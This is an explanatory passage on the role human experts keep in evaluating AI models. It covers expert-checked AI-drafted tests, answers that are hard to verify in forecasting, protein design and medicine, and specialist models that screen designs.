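AI can also do some of this work. Singh and colleagues suggest using large models before deployment to draft data formats, rules, checklists and tests, which experts in the field then check. Liang and colleagues generated 40,000 mathematics problems with very little human writing. Experts may therefore write fewer tasks and spend more time inspecting samples, settling disputed answers and finding cases the AI missed.

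The change will probably be uneven, because some answers are much easier to check than others. A hurricane forecast can be checked within days, when the storm arrives. A protein design has to be tested in a laboratory, as Onava, a protein company, did for OpenAI. The effects of medical advice may take years to appear, and doctors may disagree about whether the advice was good. In such cases, a verifier can only copy the judgement of the experts who wrote or checked it.

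Experts will also still design models, since a verifier can be an expert-designed model. In OpenAI's protein experiment, specialised models screened the general model's designs before anyone made them in a laboratory. A blind spot in the specialised models could have led them to reject good designs or let bad ones through, so somebody who understands proteins still has to build and test these models.

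Experts also do work that a test cannot replace. Brown says hurricane specialists are "more important than ever", partly because individual models can change their forecasts sharply from one run to the next. The specialists use live data from aircraft and satellites to decide which models fit the storm and how to combine them. Brown speaks for an organisation that employs such specialists, but the work is still needed because forecasters cannot tell from a high average score which model to trust on a given day.

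A company that hasn't yet decided between a general and a specialised model can start by having its experts write the test. It will need the test either way, and can reuse it when a cheaper or better model appears.
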